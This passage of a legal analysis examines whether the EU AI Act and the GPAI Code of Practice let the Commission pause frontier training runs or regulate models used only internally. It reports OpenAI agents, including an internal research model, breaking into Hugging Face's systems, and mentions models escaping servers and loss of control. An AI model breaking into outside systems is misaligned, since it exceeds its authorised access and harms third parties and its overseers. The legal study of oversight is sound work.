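
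The documentation duty in Article 53 has a small effect on training. A provider must describe how it trained and tested the model, so it needs to keep records as it does so. But a duty to have a complete file on release day does not set rules for how the company trains the model, let alone when it must stop.

### What the Commission claims

The Commission has become more confident about its position. In its questions and answers, written before the Code of Practice was finished, it accepted that "as a general matter" the Act does not apply to development before release. It then listed duties that "explicitly or implicitly" concern the development of models intended for the market: notification, documentation, and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the tension between those duties and the exclusion of development before release as one of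 the Act's main uncertainties. Three months later, the Commission's Guidelines set the start of a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run.

In its firmest statement so far, the Commission told Soares in September 2026 that providers must assess and mitigate an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

As Soares reports it, the statement does not repeat the condition that the company must intend the model for the market. The Commission needs a condition like this to connect an unreleased model with the EU, but the Act contains no category of models intended for release. In the third month of training, a company could truthfully say that it has not decided whether or where to sell the model.

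More importantly, the statement describes providers' duties. The Commission did not claim in it that it can enforce these duties before release, let alone stop a training run. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, but that is too general to settle when it can enforce them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access, run evaluations, require mitigation and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. He did not mention stopping development, and said that Europe should discourage irresponsible companies rather than ban research.

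### How the exclusion came to include models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no general exclusion for research and development. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in the negotiating text it adopted on 6 December 2022. Under that text, the Act would not have applied to any research and development activity regarding AI systems. The exclusion did not mention models. Read literally, it would have exempted development work even on a system already on sale.

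The European Parliament was more suspicious in its position of 14 June 2023. The exclusion it proposed ended when a system reached the market or entered service, did not cover testing in real-world conditions, and required the work to respect fundamental rights and other EU law. Parliament also wanted to let the Commission adopt further rules to prevent companies from abusing the exclusion.

The same position contained a separate article on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Before making one available, a provider would have had to show that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks before and throughout development.

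Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the position the European Parliament (2024) adopted the following March formally replaced its 2023 amendments. In the final Article 2(8), the negotiators kept Parliament's boundary at the market and its exception for real-world testing, dropped the Commission's power to adopt further rules against abuse, and added the words "or AI models". The chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55, replaced Parliament's article on foundation models.

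The two added words help the company a good deal. The negotiators extended the exclusion to models during the same talks in which they wrote the duties for models, so they presumably meant it to protect model developers. Without those words, the Commission could call Article 2(8) a leftover from when the Act covered only systems. The negotiators also removed Parliament's explicit language about reducing risks throughout development. They refused the Commission a power to adjust the exclusion by further rules, so they probably did not expect it to be adjusted by guidelines.

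The Commission can also find some support in this history. Parliament's 2023 text combined an exclusion for pre-market development with a duty to reduce risks during development, so Parliament evidently thought the two were compatible. It reconciled them by requiring the provider to meet the duty before putting the model on the market. Product law usually works this way, and the final Act can plausibly be read the same way.

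The drafting history would probably not decide a case. In *Wightman* (2018), a case about whether the UK could cancel Brexit, the Court of Justice accepted that a provision's origins may help to interpret it. But the Court gives more weight to the wording, the surrounding provisions and the law's objectives. The negotiators also worked largely in private, so it may be impossible to show why they added two words in late 2023.

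### If duties begin only at release

On a release-only reading, the Act imposes no duties for a model until the company places it on the EU market. On that day the company becomes a provider and must have its documentation, risk assessment, safeguards and security in place.

This reading gives full effect to Articles 2(1)(a), 2(8) and 3(63), and it fits the sentence in Recital 97 on when duties begin. It also leaves most of Article 55(1)(b) intact, because after release the provider would still have to deal with dangers that arose in training. It is consistent with the penalty rules too, since the Commission would have nothing to punish before release.

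Article 52(1) fares worse. It would still apply to a model that crosses the threshold after release. A company might use 8 × 10^24 operations before it starts selling a model, and then spend another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

The provider would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the extra training would take the model past 10^25 floating-point operations. But it would be odd if the legislature had mainly had this case in mind, because most models above the threshold will cross it during pre-training, and Recital 112 presents early notification as a way to prepare for a model's release. Recital 114's request for evaluations before release would also become little more than advice.

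The Court usually prefers an interpretation that keeps a provision useful. *Land de Sarre* (1988) concerned a rule in the Euratom Treaty that required member states to give the Commission information about plans to dispose of radioactive waste, but did not say when. France had authorised discharges from its nuclear plant at Cattenom before sending the information. The Court held that the information had to come before the authorisation, because the Commission's opinion would otherwise arrive too late to be properly considered. A notification about a powerful model similarly loses much of its value if the Commission receives it on launch day.

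The release-only reading also works badly for models whose weights anyone can download. The European Commission points out that providers of such models may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before release, because safeguards are harder to add afterwards. Under the release-only reading, this duty would begin just as the provider lost control of the model.

The release-only reading is still tenable despite these problems, since the Court will not normally let a law's purpose override clear words. The Act's stated aims also offer the company some support. Article 1(1) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists improving the internal market first, and it mentions support for innovation alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A judge who put particular weight on Article 2(8) could well adopt the release-only reading, but would have to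 treat early notification as almost an accident.

### If duties begin during training but enforcement waits for release

Under a deferred-enforcement reading, the company's duties start at the large pre-training run, but the Commission's powers over the model begin when it reaches the market. If the company assesses no risks during the first six months and then releases the model in April 2027, the Commission can investigate those six months and impose a fine. If the company abandons the model before release, the Commission can do nothing about how the company trained it.

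This reading gives Articles 52(1) and 55(1)(b) and Recitals 112 and 114 a practical effect during training. It also fits the end of Recital 97, which preserves the duty to comply when a model reaches the market after research and development. The Act's training-data rules for high-risk AI systems work in a similar way.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) gives a policy reason for early duties. He argues that the law should place responsibility on whoever controls a risk, and model developers control the architecture, the training data and the built-in safeguards. He reads the Act as requiring them to mitigate risks before release, although he cites Article 53 for this duty, which is in Article 55. His argument explains why a company should act during training, but it does not show that the Commission should be able to enforce the duty then.

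Article 2(8) is harder to reconcile with the deferred-enforcement reading. It provides that the Act "does not apply" to development before release. The deferred-enforcement reading requires those words to mean that the Commission may not yet enforce the Act, which stretches them considerably. It also depends on the narrower interpretation of Article 3(63) described above, because otherwise the model in training is not a general-purpose AI model and nobody owes any duties for it.

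Fines also pose a problem. In *Könecke* (1984), a dispute over farm aid, the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A company fined in 2027 for what it failed to do in 2026 would argue that the Act did not apply to its work at the time.

The Commission could avoid most of this by basing the fine on the release itself. It would accuse the company of placing a model on the market without having properly assessed and mitigated its risks. The company would have committed the breach in April 2027, when the Act undoubtedly applied, and its conduct during training would be evidence. A court would probably accept this.

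The approach works less well for notification. A company that first tells the Commission about its model at launch has either missed the two-week deadline by months or never had one. To give the deadline its natural meaning, the Court would have to treat Article 52(1) as an exception to Article 2(8) that applies during training. This seems a modest step, because notification is a small burden and the company can keep training the model.

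Even without formal powers, the Commission would have some influence over the training run. It could warn the company that it planned to evaluate the model as soon as the model went on sale and would consider asking for its withdrawal. A company that had to earn back the cost of training might then change or pause the run. But one that expected to earn most of its money in the United States could ignore the warning and release the model there first.

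### If duties and powers both apply during training

Under a full-reach reading, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the unfinished model and request mitigation during the run. The arguments about whether "mitigation measures" under Article 93 can include a halt would then also apply. This is the only reading under which the Commission could stop the October run.

The best argument for applying the enforcement powers before release is that some risks materialise before then. An unfinished model might escape from the company's servers or help an employee design a weapon. If the Commission had to wait for release, it would be too late to prevent the harm. The duty to mitigate risks from development also looks rather weak if it applies during training but nobody can enforce it then.

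Under the full-reach reading, Article 2(8) would still exclude planning, small experimental runs and prototypes. But nothing in the Act's articles puts the boundary at the start of a "large pre-training run". The legislature put it at placement on the market, and the Commission would be replacing that boundary with one from its own Guidelines. Article 2(1)(a) and the first part of Recital 97 would lose most of their effect for the models that people worry about most.

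The Commission might reply that specific rules prevail over general ones, so Article 55(1)(b) prevails over Article 2(8). This is not very convincing, because Article 2 determines whether the Act applies at all, and Article 3(63) contains an exclusion specific to general-purpose models.

The Commission also cannot rely comfortably on the principle that courts interpret exceptions narrowly. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as confirming the scope in Article 2(1), not as an exception to it. On this reading, the Act does not apply until a system enters service or a product reaches the market. Pistillo also argues that entry into service can include use inside the company.

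The limits on the EU's own powers are a further difficulty. Parliament and Council adopted the Act mainly under the treaty article that allows them to harmonise national laws for the internal market. In the first *Tobacco Advertising* case (2000), the Court annulled a broad advertising ban because much of it did nothing to help trade between member states. A power over a model that its developer plans to sell in the EU has a reasonable connection to the internal market, but the connection would be much weaker for a power over every large training run, whatever the company plans to do with the result. This is another reason it matters that the Commission's September statement did not mention models intended for the market.

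The rule in *Könecke* that a penalty needs a clear legal basis is probably the biggest obstacle, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a requested measure. A company that checked the Act to see whether the Commission could make it stop a pre-market run would read that the Act does not apply to pre-market development. The Commission could say that companies have known its view from the Guidelines since July 2025. But the Guidelines are not binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes, and an enforcement agency cannot create a clear legal basis by publishing its own interpretation.

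The Court could treat the powers differently. It might let the Commission ask during training whether a model will pass the compute threshold, because otherwise a company could hide the run and evade Article 52(1). It could still reject a request to stop the run. The more a measure burdens the company, the less willing a court should be to find a legal basis for it in the word "development".

Deferred enforcement seems the most likely outcome, mainly because it gives some effect to every provision in the dispute. Its probability might be a little over 50%, with the rest split fairly evenly between the other two readings. A serious accident during training could shift the odds towards the Commission by giving judges a concrete example of what happens if enforcement must wait.

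### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI recently paused some of its training voluntarily, a step the Commission might one day want to require. It did so after the discovery that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

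The question here is whether the Commission could have ordered the same, assuming that both measures concerned a new model that OpenAI had not released but planned to sell in the EU. If OpenAI was instead extending a base model that it already sold there, the Commission could have used the stronger arguments that apply to models already on the market.

If duties begin only at release, the Commission could not have used its enforcement powers on this model while it was still being trained. Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment is almost a textbook example of product-oriented development, so Article 2(8) would exempt it. The Commission could still have talked to OpenAI informally and used its powers over the company's older models.

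With deferred enforcement, the Commission could not have ordered the pause in August either, but OpenAI would have had a legal duty to consider one. If it knew that its training environments were unsafe and carried on without adequate safeguards, it might have breached Article 55, and the Commission could have raised this after release. Training would have finished by then, but the Commission could have fined the company for carelessness or asked it to withdraw the model.

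If the Commission's powers fully covered training, it might have had a legal route to intervene, but it would have had very little time. OpenAI announced its pause 16 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and ended the hold on its largest run about four days after the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. By then, the Commission could hardly have completed the evaluation required before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk. It could have tried an emergency order under its implementing regulation, but that would have added a second dispute, over whether the regulation is valid.

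The Commission would also have had to explain why a milder measure was not enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. That might have prevented agents from attacking outside computers while allowing some of the training to continue. If such restrictions had already failed, or if OpenAI could not verify that they worked, a two-week pause would have been fairly easy to defend as proportionate.

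The hold on the planned run would have been easier for the Commission to defend as proportionate, because delaying a run usually costs less than interrupting one. But the Commission would have had no model from that run to test, so it would have had to evaluate the version from which the run was due to start and argue that further training would make it more dangerous. Under the reading of the Guidelines in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the planned reinforcement learning would at least have fallen within a lifecycle that had already begun.

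The Commission could not say the same about a new pre-training run, because even on the full-reach reading there is no model to regulate before the run starts. It therefore has no clear basis for telling a company not to start a run, though it might be able to stop one as soon as it starts.

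## A developer that has signed the Code of Practice

Suppose the company that begins its large pre-training run in October 2026 has also signed the Code of Practice. By signing, it promised to continue developing a model only if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. The AI Act contains nothing as explicit about stopping development. But the promise is voluntary, the company defines what is acceptable, and the Commission cannot fine it simply for breaking the Code, so the promise is mainly useful to the Commission as evidence.

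Independent experts wrote the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model. The promise about development is in the safety and security chapter, which is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments, with more detailed "measures" under each.

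### Tests during training

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework has to take account of models in development as well as those on sale or in use. Among other things, it must contain:

- the trigger points at which the company will test a model during its lifecycle;
- the risk tiers the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
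- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to proceed, and if so how.

The Commission could use the estimates to learn, before a training run starts, that a more dangerous model is coming.

The company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If the company learned on 1 October that its training run would pass 10^25 operations, and used all the time the Act and the Code allow, it would notify the Commission on 15 October, finalise the framework on 12 November and send it on 19 November. A company that already sells such models should have a framework and only need to update it.

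The company chooses its own trigger points, which it can define by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development or who has access to the model. It might decide to test whenever the total computation doubles, starting at 10^25 operations. If a run used 10^26 operations at a steady rate over a hundred days, the company would test on days 10, 20, 40 and 80. The longest gap between tests would be the last one, when the model is becoming most capable, so testing at fixed intervals, such as every two weeks, would probably be safer.

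These tests can be "lighter-touch", for example automated, and do not have to meet the Code's detailed standards for evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

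The Code requires a full assessment before the company places the model on the market, and again whenever something materially undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risks. A company whose interim tests look reassuring could therefore finish training a new model without formally deciding that the risks were acceptable.

### The promise not to proceed

Under Commitment 4, a signatory must decide "whether or not to proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, depending on whether the risks are acceptable. Under the stricter Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with any of these "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

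If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will not be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. In particular, it must:

- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
- implement safety or security mitigations;
- identify and analyse the risks again, and decide again whether they are acceptable.

Stopping a training run is not on the list, but the sentence before the list allows development only if the risk is acceptable. Read literally, that sentence requires the company to stop developing the model until a new assessment shows that the risk is acceptable.

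This is more sensibly read as requiring the company to stop the work that creates the risk, such as reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, while allowing training that reduces it. It cannot mean that all training must stop, because that would rule out one of the obvious ways to make the model acceptable. Samwald and colleagues, for example, list training a model to refuse certain requests, a form of fine-tuning, as a safety mitigation. In practice, the two kinds of training would often be hard to separate, because one run can make a model both more capable and better behaved.

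Because of the timing of assessments, a company in the middle of pre-training could also say that it has not yet made a formal decision, so it has not found any risk unacceptable. The Commission would answer that Measure 4.2 allows development only if the company *has* found the risks acceptable. The wording favours the Commission, although the company has support from the timetable for full assessments. The best way to reconcile the wording with the timetable is probably to require at least a provisional judgement at each trigger point.

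The Code instructs readers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which helps the Commission. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for risk inside the company. It interprets the Code much as a lawyer would interpret legislation, by its wording, context and purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. Under that principle, the word "development" in Measure 4.2 should have some effect of its own. Proportionality would still favour a narrow pause over a general one.

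Commitment 8 also affects who would order a pause. The Code suggests that executives in charge of research or products should manage the risks, that another executive without those responsibilities should monitor this work, and that a board committee should oversee both. The Code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto, so the decision to stop a training run may well belong to the executive responsible for completing it.

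### Whether the promise binds the company

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard prepared at the Commission's request). The Commission and the Board of member states have confirmed that this Code is adequate for that purpose. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

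Breaking the Code does not prove an infringement either, since a signatory might comply with Article 55 in some other way. Article 101 does not list a breach of a code as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to prove that the company infringed Article 55, using the breach as evidence. If it succeeded, it would also have to consider the company's Code commitments when setting the fine. The legal analysis *The AI Act's GPAI Code* therefore describes the Code as "uniquely embedded" in the enforcement of the rules for models.

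The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and does not extend existing ones. So if Article 55 does not bind a company before release, the Code cannot change that. But if Article 55 does apply during training, the Code is good evidence of what compliance requires. A company that kept training a model after tests showed it had crossed the company's own limit would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk.

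The Commission might argue that signatories have already conceded the point, because in the chapter's preamble they "recognise" that providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, including before a model reaches the market. This would make it harder for a signatory to complain that it had no warning. But a company cannot give the Commission new powers by signing the Code, and any penalty would still need a clear basis in the Act.

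The European Commission confirms that a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, so a developer could in principle withdraw as soon as its tests reveal an unacceptable risk. It would then have to demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, and the Commission would presumably ask why it withdrew at that point.

Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can no longer impose the Code on everyone. The Commission could make a signatory's promise legally binding only if the company offered it again as a commitment under Article 93(3).

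Consumer law offers another route, though not a very promising one. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. A national authority would have to show that this was likely to affect consumers' decisions. It could then order the company to stop the misleading advertising, but the company could comply by no longer mentioning the Code and continue training.

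### When the Commission disagrees about the risk

The provider sets its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also justify why these criteria keep the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model or its safeguards fail. Leading laboratories already had similar policies, and Anthropic describes the Code's mandatory frameworks as building on its Responsible Scaling Policy.

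Say the company sets its highest cyber tier at a model that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Halfway through reinforcement learning, the model succeeds in three of ten attempts, each time with a few hints from an engineer. The company decides that the model is below the tier and continues training. The AI Office thinks that a model this close to the tier is already too dangerous to develop further.

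On these facts the company has followed its framework, so the Commission cannot accuse it of violating that framework. It could challenge the framework itself, most easily by arguing that the safety margin is too small. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and the framework to be state of the art, and a court can review both, at least in principle. The Commission could also argue, without relying on the Code, that the risk breaches Article 55 regardless of the company's criteria.

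The company would reply that the Commission approved a Code under which providers set the criteria, and that the AI Office had read this framework months earlier without objecting. The second argument is fairly weak, because EU courts protect a company's legitimate expectations only if an authority has given it precise assurances, and silence is rarely enough. Still, judges may hesitate to overrule the company's technical judgement if it is reasonable, unless the Commission has strong test results of its own.

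The Code may also give companies a reason to set loose criteria, because a company that crosses strict, precise limits gives the Commission much clearer evidence against it than one with vague limits. A company can also revise its limits, even during a training run, but it must record the reasons in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 about the enforcement of the Act and the Code. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. They also called for the full range of enforcement, "from evaluations to market removal and fines" in Uuk's summary, which does not mention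 halting training.

The Commission can check what signatories do. They must keep records of the key decisions in their risk management and hand them over on request. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must also give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how it decided to proceed with development. The report comes too late to influence that decision, but it must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company normally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The Commission should therefore know more about the next round of post-training on an existing model than about the first training run of a new one.

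### Signatories and refusals

When the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The page does not explain why the list is shorter. Companies can drop off it because they merged or closed, as well as because they withdrew, so the lower number is not good evidence that signatories have turned against the Code.

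OpenAI and xAI have made the same promise about halting training, because Commitment 4 is in the chapter that both signed. xAI did not sign the other two chapters, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mishcon de Reya, and it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Its refusal does not exempt it from the Act. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, Article 55 applies to that model as it would to one of OpenAI's. Meta must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with those in the Code.

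This comparison would let the Commission raise Measure 4.2 with a company that never agreed to it. The Commission could ask Meta under what conditions it would stop developing a model and, if Meta had no answer, treat that as a sign of weak risk management. Companies outside the Code may also face more requests for information and for access to test their models. Meta therefore avoids making a promise that the Commission could cite against it, but it probably gets more questions. The Commission has no greater power to stop training at OpenAI than at Meta, though it has better evidence in OpenAI's case.

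### OpenAI's framework as a test

Pandit, the Trinity College researcher, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies keep their Code commitments, such as adding new safeguards when risks become unacceptable. OpenAI is a good test case because it has published its rules in some detail. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But OpenAI says an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

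OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and training can continue in the meantime. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Neither threshold automatically stops a training run. The Critical rule would require a halt only if OpenAI could not make development safe enough by other means, such as isolating the model better. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can reject these, so it could overrule a recommendation to pause and still have followed the procedure. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

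In a hypothetical case, OpenAI is running reinforcement learning on a model it already sells in the EU. It tests the new version and rates it Critical for cyberattacks. The advisory group finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends a pause, but leadership continues the run. The Commission could demand the records under Article 91. They would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew about a serious risk and failed to mitigate it, and the Commission could use them to seek a fine for breaching Article 55.

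To request a pause, the Commission would still need its own evaluation of the model. It would also have to show that "mitigation measures" can include a halt, and the Code offers support for both sides. The Commission could point out that OpenAI has accepted, as a normal part of managing risk, that development sometimes has to stop. OpenAI could reply that the Code separates mitigation from the decision not to proceed, and that none of the Code's examples of safety mitigations is a pause in training. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the list of examples is open-ended.

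OpenAI wrote in its May announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". It could also argue, then, that its rule on safeguards during development is one of these practices and so does not show what Article 55 demands. This argument is harder to accept because OpenAI has linked the policy to its work on EU compliance. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, presents both frameworks as part of the company's work to support the Code.

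The Commission could also cite OpenAI's voluntary pause in August 2026 as evidence that a leading laboratory can stop reinforcement learning for two weeks and stay in business. This would help show that a similar request was proportionate. However, if the Commission treated every voluntary precaution as a new legal minimum, companies would have a reason to take fewer precautions, or at least to publish less about them.

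This evidence would matter much less for the company behind the new October run, because it has not yet placed the model on the market. Unless the Commission's powers already apply in full during training, the Commission could use the broken promise only after release, if at all.

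## A model used only inside the company that built it

An AI laboratory can benefit from a model without selling it. Its engineers can use the model to write training code, run experiments and diagnose failing training runs, so that the next model is ready sooner. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in May 2025. According to Google, AlphaEvolve made the company's data centres more efficient and improved the training of the models it runs on.

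Companies' internal models also tend to be their best. METR, a group that tests advanced models, estimated that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones (cited by Pistillo).

If the Commission could stop a company from using a model internally, it could slow the training of the next model without forbidding it. The Commission has a reasonable case against a model with systemic risk if staff in the EU use it as part of a larger system. Its case is much weaker if all the staff are in California. It has no clear power to stop the next model's training in either situation.

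*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. Andrš wrote it after OpenAI disclosed that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face. She thinks the question matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because this often happens inside the company.

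Andrš claims only that unreleased models "may" fall under the Act. That seems about right, because none of the Act's articles mentions internal models. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. A month after Andrš, Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that the Act covered the internal model, because other OpenAI models also took part in the break-in.

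### Four ways to cover internal use

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, expressly mentions this kind of use, but the AI Act does not. Apollo's page introduced a memorandum by Pistillo, which he later revised into a chapter of a Cambridge commentary on EU law for general-purpose AI. He examines four phrases in Article 2(1) that could cover a company's internal use of an AI *system*.

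The most straightforward way for the Act to cover an internal model is through "putting into service", because the definition in Article 3(11) includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making available, which requires neither a sale nor a second company. The system must also serve its intended purpose, which the provider decides. A laboratory that builds a coding agent for its engineers and gives its Paris office access has therefore put the agent into service. This seems right, since it is hard to see what "own use" could mean if it excluded a developer using its own system.

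Pistillo also asks whether internal use could count as "placing on the market". This would require the company to supply the system "in the course of a commercial activity", another phrase the Act leaves undefined. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation uses similar words to cover goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the phrase has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its own staff.

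Pistillo himself doubts this reading because it strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The Blue Guide gives another reason to doubt it. Under the Guide, a company that makes a product for its own use generally does not place it on the market, although some product laws cover own use as well. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" explicitly includes own use of systems, which suggests that the legislature did not think "placing on the market" already included it.

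Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. The definition of a deployer does not exclude a company that built the system itself. Pistillo concludes that an EU laboratory, or the EU staff of a foreign one, could be a deployer of an internal system developed anywhere in the world.

Finally, Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. In Pistillo's example, a foreign laboratory runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with employees in the EU, who use them. Slaughter and May (2026) warn that the boundary between intended use in the EU and incidental use further downstream is uncertain. Sending a European office a complete training recipe every week would clearly count as intended use, but emailing it a single chart might not.

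Even if the Act covers a laboratory as a deployer (Article 2(1)(b)) or because of its system's output (Article 2(1)(c)), this may have little effect. Both provisions concern only systems, whereas the duty to mitigate systemic risk falls on providers of *models*. Deployers also have few duties unless their system is high-risk.

### From the system to the model

Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers that put AI *systems* into service, but it applies to providers of general-purpose *models* only if they place those models on the market. A company could therefore accept that it has put its internal agent into service but deny that it has placed the underlying model on the market. It would also argue that Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

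Pistillo could reply with his broad reading of "placing on the market", but he finds an argument from Recital 97 more persuasive. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service. Bare weights are of little use to an engineer. The model needs software that lets it read files, run code and start jobs on a cluster, and once it has that software it is part of a system. Pistillo's argument then runs as follows:

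1. The laboratory builds its unreleased model into a research agent.
2. It gives staff in the EU access to the agent, which puts the agent into service for the laboratory's own use.
3. Under Recital 97, the model inside the agent now counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties in Article 53 therefore apply to the model, as do those in Article 55 if it carries systemic risk.

Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but not to those built on the most capable ones. He acknowledges one possible explanation, that the duties for general-purpose models are in some ways a lighter version of the rules for systems.

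The third step is the weak point because it rests on Recital 97, and a recital cannot depart from a law's articles. Pistillo himself uses this rule to reject a broad reading of Recital 109, which seems to free anyone who merely uses a general-purpose model for scientific research from the duties for models. The company would want a judge to apply the rule to Recital 97 too. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define placing on the market as supply on the EU market, and giving a model to the company's own engineers hardly fits that definition.

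The Commission would answer that Recital 97 only explains an unclear definition, which recitals are allowed to do. The recital's wording partly supports each side. It provides that the duties for models should "continue to apply" once the model is part of a system, which suggests that the drafters had in mind a model already on sale, such as one that a company offers through an API and then builds into a chatbot. But if the model were always on sale already, the drafters would not have needed to add that it "should be considered" placed on the market.

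A court seems slightly more likely than not to accept Pistillo's argument when the model poses systemic risk. The argument would probably succeed more easily in a dispute over information than in one over a large fine, because a fine needs a clear legal basis.

### The exception for internal processes

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models if it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect people's rights. A company that used its model only to reformat old code would probably qualify.

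The European Commission adds a third condition in its questions and answers, which is that the model must not be a model with systemic risk. On this reading of the recital, a laboratory cannot use the exception for its most capable model, even if the internal task is harmless.

However, losing the exception does not by itself place a model on the market. Under the Commission's answer, the exception matters only after a provider has built the model into its own system and then sold that system or put it into service. If nobody in the EU has received or used the system, the company does not need an exception.

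Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes a similar example in the Commission's Guidelines, which count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to what it supplies to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. In Bird & Bird's summary, this example applies whether or not the model carries systemic risk.

This gives the Commission a second argument against a company that uses its model for much of the work of building the next commercial one. It could say that this internal use is essential for providing a product. The company would reply that "providing" a product means supplying the one customers already have, and that its engineers built models before they had this help. The company's reading fits the words better. But if the Commission is right about systemic risk, it does not need to win this argument for the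 largest models.

### Research and testing

A laboratory might also argue that its internal model is exempt as a research tool. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not cover a system or model, or its output, if the company built it and put it into service only for scientific research and development. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), this one continues to apply once the model is in use.

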